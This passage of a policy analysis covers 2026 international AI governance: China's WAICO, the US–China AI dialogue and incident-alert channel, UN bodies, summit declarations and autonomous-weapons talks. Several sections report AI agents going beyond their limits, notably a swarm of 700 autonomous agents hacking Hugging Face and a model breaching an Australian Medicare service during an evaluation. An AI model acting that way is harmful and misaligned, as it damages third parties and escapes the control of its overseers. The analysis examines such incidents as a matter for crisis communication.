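WAICO's rules support the claim that it is inclusive. It sets no political conditions for membership, and under its agreement members pay according to a scale and consider geographical balance when choosing a chair. Countries that the United States has not invited into Pax Silica get a vote in WAICO. They also have practical reasons to join. Kazakhstan's draft mentioned exchanging good practice and narrowing the technological gap. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over the next five years (The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*). China also offered 30 countries help with a weather-warning system, according to *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service.

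The benefits are modest so far. The training amounts to 1,000 places a year, shared among most of the world's countries. Chatham House expects the places to go through centres linked to regional groups such as the African Union, so they may not depend on WAICO membership.

China's role in creating the organisation supports the more suspicious reading. Magliveras writes that China alone has devised and carried out the project so far. China chose the site, wants many more members from the developing world, and makes the models that give the organisation much of its appeal. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to write the rules would gain little support without those models. Aligning technical standards through WAICO could also greatly benefit Chinese suppliers, since a ministry that adopts standards built around their products will find it easier to keep buying them. Magliveras adds that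 China might use WAICO's work to shape discussions at the United Nations.

None of this shows that the members will do what Beijing wants. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have their own interests, and the other members together could outvote China. But they may not often want to if China supplies the training and the technology. A better test will come when the Council first has to decide on a proposal that Beijing opposes, or when the Secretariat fills its senior posts.

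For now, the models probably give China more influence than the organisation does. WAICO can offer little reward for loyalty, because Argentina can download Qwen as easily as Laos can. The October draft could change that. If Beijing began to refuse some exports of its best weights, it could exempt WAICO members, which would make membership much more valuable and much harder to give up.

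## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026 and its incident channel

While China was recruiting members for WAICO, it was preparing its first AI talks with the Trump administration. By the end of September 2026, the two governments had agreed on a standing dialogue and on a line for warning each other of AI incidents.

### From Beijing to New York

The talks became urgent in spring 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed officials in Washington and elsewhere with its reported skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic at first released it only to selected partners. Both governments had reason to worry, because criminals with such a model could attack banks or hospitals in either country.

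Trump visited Beijing in May. On 14 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing AI guardrails, Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, and that China was interested because the United States was ahead. Five days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not mention a protocol, and Asia Society found that Washington had issued no matching announcement.

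The two governments left the subject mainly to their trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described this as a practical choice, because the trade teams already met often and reliably. It predicted that the talks would therefore lean towards trade questions, including export controls. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first session would take place before Xi's visit to Washington.

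The dialogue took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side, with the trade representative Jamieson Greer. This was the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI only in a single sentence at the end. Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had already held a round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism.

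In New York the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Fudan's forecast about export controls was therefore wrong for the first session.

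Bessent said on CNBC the next day that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line, and that the United States wanted to start work on protocols for the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state actors in cyberspace. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that senior officials planned to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The same officials were also negotiating over their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, and Bessent would not say clearly whether they had agreed to extend it.

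### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House published the visit's results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September, with AI as the seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages on AI side by side.

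| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
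| Word for the technology | The presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of such an agreement |

The passages match much more closely than the two readouts from Geneva did, so officials probably negotiated the text. The Chinese version leaves out the new name, which may only mean that Beijing did not want to adopt Trump's vocabulary. But "super intelligence" normally means AI far beyond human ability, and a Chinese engineer who took the term literally might think the dialogue excluded every model now in use.

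Neither text commits anyone to test or limit a model, or to report a particular kind of failure. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Below its eight items, the Chinese foreign ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI system caused an incident between warships or aircraft, officers might well use the military channel before the new civilian one.

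The presidents also differed on how dangerous AI was. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Soon afterwards Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set limits on the dialogue, writing in a post that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China, by contrast, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

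### Did the November session take place?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the dialogue session promised for November took place. As of 17 November, the day before Asian and Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

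The governments may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the session. At a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Americans expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. In Phoenix TV's account, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade, science and culture but did not take up Bessent's AI agenda.

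Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent described an agreement between them on military AI, which is covered below. The Reuters account of the interview contains nothing about test methods or the incident channel. Officials may have discussed both in private, or the working session may have been postponed. Presidents can endorse a warning line, but somebody else has to decide which failures to report and in what form, and it is hard to see who has done that without a working session.

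### What is known about the incident channel

Each government has published one sentence about the channel. Bessent has given somewhat more detail, saying that either government could use it to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In November the two countries were still setting it up.

EconoTimes found no public answer to what counts as a reportable incident, who staffs the line, or what each side should do after an alert. The published texts do not require either side to send a warning or acknowledge one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what an alert would contain. The governments may have settled some of this privately, since officials sometimes keep thresholds secret. But companies would have to supply most of the information, and they cannot follow a threshold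 they have not been told about.

The threshold for reporting incidents is hard to set because the channel would be useless if it were too low or too high. If officials had to report every AI agent that broke into another company's computers, the other side would get too many messages to read closely. If they had to report only catastrophes, the line might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

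Bessent's phrase about each side's own models also leaves a gap for open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic run their closed models on servers they control, so they can usually trace an incident to those models. But a criminal group in a third country can download an open-weight Chinese model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack an American power company. Beijing would probably learn of the attack from the Americans. It would be better to ask whichever government first detects a serious incident to report it, regardless of who built the model.

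Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposes a sensible minimum for the incident channel: each side would name its points of contact, and the two would agree on classes of incident and on emergency procedures. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun as saying that such a channel does not require strategic trust, only the recognition that both countries are vulnerable. The channel would be their first arrangement made specifically for AI crises.

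### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The incident channel did not exist yet. If it had, Bessent's rule would have required Washington to call Beijing, because the agents ran on an American company's models.

But the US government would first have had to find out. Hugging Face could have seen an intruder without knowing who had sent it, and OpenAI could have recognised its own agents once it looked in the right place. News of an incident can then take months to get from a company to a government. In June an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurer, during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that patient records were exposed. Australia's government did not hear of the breach until September, according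 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), even though Australia is an American ally and OpenAI was not suspected of spying for the US government.

Next, an official would have had to decide whether the attack was serious enough to report. The victim was an American company, so on a strict reading the attack did not threaten China's national security and did not need to be reported. A broader reading seems wiser, because Chinese companies publish their models on Hugging Face, and an intruder who altered those files could have spread harmful code to users in China within hours.

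It is also unclear who would have answered the call. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the arrangement with He Lifeng's trade team, but neither office investigates hacking. A warning to a trade negotiator in Beijing would have helped only if somebody had quickly passed it to CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency centre, which could have told Chinese companies to stop downloading from the site.

A useful first message could have been short, telling Beijing that agents from an American company were attacking Hugging Face, that no American agency had ordered it, which files to distrust, and when to expect the next update. The Americans could have sent this before they understood the cause. They would have been much more reluctant to explain how the agents found a way in and worked together, because a reader could use those details to do the same. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited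 technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details, and the short message would qualify.

Bessent publicly blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and said that the laboratories must answer for what they do. That is a reasonable view of liability, but an official who regards an escaped agent as a company's problem may not see it as something to report to a foreign power.

The channel would matter more if the nationalities were reversed and 700 agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American platform. Many people in Washington would suspect the Chinese state, and a prompt call from Beijing could prevent retaliation. But Washington would find the call hard to believe, since a government that had ordered the attack could also claim that the agents had escaped. Carter had the same trouble believing Brezhnev's hotline message about Afghanistan.

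### The calls China did not answer

China's record with crisis lines is worse than the Soviet Union's. Lim and Kok point to May 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The two countries had set up a direct line between their presidents a year earlier, but when President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, Jiang did not take a call for a week.

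On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. For hours American diplomats could not get Chinese officials to answer their calls. China held the crew for 11 days.

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, saying it was used for spying. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over a phone line the two ministries had opened in 2008. China refused, and its defence ministry said a few days later that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

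In all three cases the equipment worked and the Americans wanted to talk first. In 1999 and 2001 China had lost people, so answering quickly could have looked like accepting an explanation before the leadership had decided what to demand. China's refusal in 2023 was more openly a punishment. Chinese officials below the top also have little freedom to speak before the leaders have settled a position, so not answering is the safe choice for them.

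An AI warning line could avoid part of this problem by carrying written notices that need no immediate reply. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where officers exchange notices of missile tests and similar events around the clock. A duty officer can receive such a notice without a decision by the leadership. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents too. A similar channel would suit AI better than a telephone line between leaders, and the receiving government could act on a technical warning while it decided how to reply.

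In September 2015 Washington and Beijing also agreed on a similar channel, a hotline for problems in handling each other's requests for help against cybercrime. It was part of ministerial talks on cybercrime that last met in 2017. Manoj Harjani of RSIS told Lim and Kok that an AI notification system was easily within reach, and that the real question was whether the two sides would use it. The history supports his point about use at least as well as his point about feasibility. Regular test messages would help, because each side would learn early if the other had stopped answering.

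### The Shenzhen understanding

On 20 November, a day after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

If both sides hold to it, the understanding is wider than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because the presidents at Lima spoke of maintaining human control, while Bessent spoke of human involvement. An officer who presses a button on a computer's advice is involved but does not control much. Bessent's two versions also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of a single target, but "major military actions"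 might not, and Bessent did not specify which decisions are covered.

Chinese statements support the general idea of human control more clearly than the military promise. Xinhua and Euronews both reported Xi's appeal in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control, but he had used almost the same words in Washington in September, when nobody reported a military agreement. His words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it. After Lima, each government published nearly the same sentence, and a Chinese text with the military wording would make the Shenzhen understanding similarly firm. For now, it is best to treat the understanding as a summary of a private conversation, given on television by an American official whose government wants credit for it.

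### Knowledge in one office, power in another

Asia Society's analysis of the dialogue starts from what it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model are usually not the officials who can make decisions about it. According to the analysis, this gap could stop the talks from producing results even if the presidents wanted them to. The table simplifies Asia Society's map of the two governments.

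| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Cyber threats | NSA, CISA, the White House's national cyber director | Cyberspace Administration, the police and state security ministries |
| Chips and industry | Commerce Department | Industry ministry and the state planning agency |
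| Talks with the rival | Treasury, State Department | Trade negotiators, foreign ministry |
| Direct access to the president | Bessent | He Lifeng; Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

CAISI, a small centre inside the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it examine their models, but it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

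That pause resulted from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a classified process, led by the national security agencies in coordination with CAISI, to measure how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The order encourages, but does not require, the model's developer to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

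Under the order, the agencies that deal with foreign hackers will see the test results, but it doesn't settle who decides what happens next. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export law rather than the new process to block foreign access to Fable 5. Asia Society says several agencies are still competing for the lead, and it expects companies to resist secret tests.

Secrecy also makes the order awkward for diplomacy. The government classified the benchmark because the thresholds could reveal what American hackers can do. Yet the incident channel lacks a shared threshold, and Bessent has promised to exchange best practices for testing. American negotiators could discuss general methods with their Chinese counterparts but could not tell them which score the US government considers dangerous.

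China has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a model off the Chinese market, since companies must register generative AI services with it and large developers must pass a security assessment. But it has mainly regulated online content and data, and no Chinese agency specialises in the risks of frontier models. The nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes. The association does no testing itself, but some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, so American officials would find it an awkward partner. He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo and has access to Xi, but his work is in trade and finance.

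Asia Society thinks the risk of AI helping someone build nuclear or biological weapons may be the easiest technical subject to begin with. Neither government wants such abilities to spread. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, and a Chinese standards committee listed the same dangers in its 2025 safety framework. Asia Society considers cyberattacks much more sensitive, because Washington accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and stealing its technology. But cyberattacks are what the executive order measures, and the Hugging Face case suggests they will be the most common reason to use the incident channel.

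The argument about expertise is strongest for joint testing, where each side needs people who understand the other's methods and are allowed to discuss their own. A warning line requires less expertise, because once engineers have helped set the threshold and write the forms, a trained duty officer can pass on a company's notice without being able to evaluate the model. If the dialogue can achieve only one of the two before its officials change, the warning line is the more realistic choice.

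### Are the talks worth having?

Much of the case for the talks is that they require little of either side. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the New York meeting was a success simply because both sides agreed to continue. Chen thinks substantive talks will follow once the two sides trust each other more, and that harder subjects such as distillation and AI weapons can wait. Sun does not think the incident channel needs even that much trust. Sun's argument seems stronger, because nobody can say when the two sides will trust each other more, and a warning about escaped agents is useful even if they don't.

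Sceptics can point to the motives each side attributes to the other. Bessent said in May that China was talking because it was behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Both claims reassure a domestic audience and imply that the claimant's own country can wait for better terms. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that month for AI companies to slow down for safety, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Beijing objects to safety measures that would stop it from catching up.

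Another objection is that the dialogue leaves out the companies, whose staff cause and detect most incidents. Harjani said that the companies would keep seeking an advantage whatever the governments agreed. That is true, but it is a stronger reason to doubt that they will show restraint than to doubt the incident channel. Companies can report an escaped agent while still competing, and each government could require such reports at home without the other's consent.

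The talks have at least continued despite disputes that might have ended them. The New York session came 12 days after the American accusation of industrial-scale distillation. On 12 November, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) complained that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports, but still argued for more dialogue. The Commerce Department filed its rule against remote access to chips four days later, and Xi met Trump three days after that. In 2024, by contrast, China had ended the nuclear talks over the Taiwan dispute.

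This is encouraging, but Beijing had other reasons to stay. In September it obtained a state visit, progress on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction and an extension of the trade truce. Cancelling the AI session would have disrupted a trade meeting it wanted. Chip curbs may also hurt China less than they once did. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, though the new rule was aimed at chips those companies rent abroad.

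So far the chip disputes have not stopped the presidents from meeting or endorsing general principles. It is unknown whether the disputes have slowed talks between specialists, because no public evidence shows that specialists met after the November rule. If they did not meet, the cause may have been the curbs, the shortage of qualified officials or a crowded summit calendar.

Putting AI under the trade teams could matter more than any single chip rule. It gave the dialogue senior negotiators and regular meetings, which the Geneva talks lacked. It also tied the dialogue to the trade truce, which expires in January. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle the truce and the tariff cuts. If they fail, He and Bessent may have no further trade talks at which to discuss AI.

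## United Nations forums and talks on military AI

If the trade truce lapses in January, the AI dialogue may lapse too, but the United Nations General Assembly will still meet. The United States, China and Russia have seats there regardless of their relations, alongside 190 other states, few of which build frontier models. China wants the UN to be the main place for writing rules on AI, the United States wants it to write as few rules as possible, and Russia has voted against several UN resolutions on military AI.

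### The paired resolutions of 2024

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and one by China. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and encouraged states to support testing and safeguards. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, was about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. The American text had more than 120 co-sponsors and the Chinese text more than 140.

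Co-sponsoring committed governments to little, because resolutions of this kind are not binding. The Chinese resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase Beijing uses to argue against export controls, but Washington tightened its chip controls again that December. Both resolutions also exclude military AI.

Yet the two governments could not agree on even this much in bilateral talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, between the two resolutions, and issued no joint statement. A government can join a list of 120 countries more easily than it can sign a text with one rival, because joining the list will not look like a concession to that rival.

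### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the research once a year. No more than two may come from any one country, and the United States and China have two each. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all member states, at which the panel presents its findings.

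The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States had turned against the panel by then and voted no, along with Paraguay. China and Russia voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate.

The panel's mandate, however, is to describe evidence without prescribing policy. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no recommendations when they presented the first report in July because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's work. This is probably wise for a group that includes both Americans and Chinese, who can more easily agree that methods of controlling AI lag behind its abilities than on who should slow down. But the panel also warns in the report that by the time the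 evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Governments that accept this warning will have to look elsewhere for advice on what to do.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, scientists and campaign groups attended. The United States took part only at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, talked about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. In September, by contrast, the United States sent its treasury secretary to discuss AI with China's vice-premier.

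Organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Most UN members are developing countries, and a ministry with few engineers and no large data centre may see the loss of control over a frontier model as a problem for the countries that build them. The two priorities also overlap, since a country needs skilled people to test a model. But the ranking suits China, which offers training places and free models, better than it suits those who hope the UN will concentrate on the most dangerous systems. The United States sent a junior delegation, which made it easier for Beijing to present itself as the more attentive power.

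Experts at a Brookings event later in July disagreed about the meeting's value. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. A second session is due in New York in May 2027, together with a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised the dialogue. The dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, but the panel's mandate runs for three years. Unless the Assembly extends the dialogue, the panel will still be writing reports after the dialogue meant to discuss them has ended.

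### Who signed at the AI summits

A separate series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The host chooses the guests, so these summits do not include every bloc, but the signatures on their declarations show what the two leading powers could accept at the time.

| Summit | Text | United States | China | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU |
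| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement | Signed | Did not sign | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | About 60 countries and organisations |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Almost 90 countries and organisations |

Decisions to sign have followed the content of the statements more closely than relations between Washington and Beijing. The Seoul statement dealt with thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become intolerable. China attended the summit but did not sign, even though it sent officials to Geneva that same month for its first AI talks with the United States. The Paris statement was about access, jobs and the environment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about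 AI opportunity, not AI safety.

In New Delhi, both powers accepted a declaration about sharing the benefits of AI, with voluntary commitments. The text from the first summit is still the only one both have signed that warns of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models.

Washington also refused to endorse the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI that grew out of Bletchley. Bengio chairs this report too. The American government had backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second. About 30 countries, including China, backed the second edition, which came out on 3 February. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

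This refusal is hard to explain as a way to avoid commitments, because the review recommends no policies. The United States voted against the UN panel the following week. Together, the refusal and the vote suggest that the administration objects less to particular rules than to international bodies gaining authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. The United States did sign the summit's declaration, which gave no institution any authority.

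### Military AI and the REAIM summits

The UN's panel and dialogue are not allowed to discuss military AI. The best-known meetings on the subject are the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint" that stressed, among other things, human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

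Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its text contained 20 principles, such as clear chains of command, proper testing and human responsibility for weapons that use AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and neither the United States nor China did.

China left after the first and vaguest text, perhaps because the later ones were more specific. The American withdrawal probably owes more to the change of president, since the Biden administration had endorsed the blueprint and promoted its own declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 states joined. The countries with the most advanced military AI are now outside the process. The organisers did not invite Russia to the first two summits, which made agreement easier but excluded one of the countries using the most drones in war.

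The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where Russia cannot be excluded. In December 2024 the Assembly passed their resolution on the subject, which mainly asked states for their views, with 159 votes in favour. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

### The vote on nuclear command

The Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8 in November 2025, with 44 abstentions, to approve a resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Mexico and other non-nuclear states wanted the nuclear powers to declare publicly that such systems would stay under human control. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

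The resolution would have let states without nuclear weapons help define what counts as control, which helps explain the American vote even though the Lima statement endorsed the same principle. Early-warning and command systems are among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets, and a public doctrine invites questions about how they work. Biden and Xi did not have to answer such questions when they made a similar promise to each other.

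The vote is therefore poor evidence that either government plans to let a machine make launch decisions. It suggests that the nuclear powers will accept limits on AI in this field, if at all, only in talks among themselves. The Assembly can show them that most of the world wants a commitment, but it can't make them explain one.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The longest-running international talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Such weapons have become much more attractive during the war in Ukraine because jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can recognise a tank and steer itself over the last kilometre can finish its attack without the link. The main worry is that these weapons will kill people whom a soldier would have spared, and that nobody will be clearly responsible.

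The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has also been used to ban blinding laser weapons. Its parties decided in 2013 to take up the subject. They work by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, and an expert group then began drafting possible elements of an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the head of the Red Cross asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

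Governments missed that deadline, but a conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 ended after four in the morning on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. A Russian dispute over the rights of observers had disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The pledge leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A diplomat who took part said that the military powers had put up many obstacles to a binding protocol, but that "at least it remains a possibility".

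The three main military powers disagree with the majority in different ways:

- The United States argues that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Its own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can mean very little judgment if a commander thinks that appropriate. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the policy within 90 days.
- Russia also says that existing law is enough, and it has resisted a new treaty most openly.
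- China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. They would have to operate with no human control at all, be impossible to stop, strike indiscriminately and change their own behaviour in ways that nobody expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would cost China almost nothing.

Washington's position in Geneva is consistent with the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The two presidents who made that promise can each decide what involvement means, but under a treaty 126 other governments would also have a say in that definition.

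Either the United States or Russia could have blocked the new mandate under the consensus rule. The most likely reason they didn't is that the other states could have negotiated elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions gave up on consensus talks and wrote their own treaties, in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. By staying in the Geneva talks, a government can weaken a text that its critics might otherwise write without it.

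Those critics also have a reason to stay. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) points out that the reluctant countries are the ones with the technology. A treaty without them might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would mainly restrain armies that have few of them. So the majority must choose between a strong text that the leading military powers ignore and a weak one that they sign. The two-year mandate puts off that choice until 2028.

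### Russia's part

Russia matters far more in these talks than in the development of frontier models, because consensus gives it a veto. It used the rules to obstruct the expert group in March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, and for a time the experts could meet only informally. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against.

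The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but joined Russia in voting against a similar one in November 2025, giving Moscow a more important partner than it had before. Washington and Moscow are on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, where these weapons are developing fastest, but they agree that outsiders should not write rules for them.

Their agreement has not produced a channel for talks, and they lost an old one when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, frequent notifications and a joint commission to settle disputes. Most of these arrangements had stopped working long before the treaty expired. Inspections halted in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, the commission last met in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The two governments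 had also opened talks on strategic stability in 2021, including a working group on new capabilities that would have been a good place to discuss AI. Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

On the day the treaty expired, the American military command in Europe announced that the United States and Russia would restore high-level military contact. Officers could use that contact, or the older centres for exchanging missile notices, to explain an accident with an AI system. But there is no public sign of a US–Russian channel set up for AI.

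The contacts that Russian officials do describe are about business. In October 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign investment, said that Russia and the United States were discussing joint AI data centres, as the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported in *Дмитриев рассказал о встрече Путина с Уиткоффом* (2026). Dmitriev's job is to attract such deals, so the claim needs American confirmation. The United States still restricts sales of advanced chips to Russia, so a joint data centre would need either an exception or Chinese hardware.

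Russia has mostly supported China on AI safety. It is a founding member of China's AI organisation, and in September Putin welcomed a Chinese proposal for international cooperation in developing AI and preventing its risks, as RIA Novosti's *Путин: Россия приветствует инициативу КНР* (2026) reported. Russia gives up little by doing so, since it has few frontier models to restrain and can gain from access to Chinese ones. This also lets Russia favour cooperation on civilian AI in Shanghai while it resists rules for military AI in Geneva.

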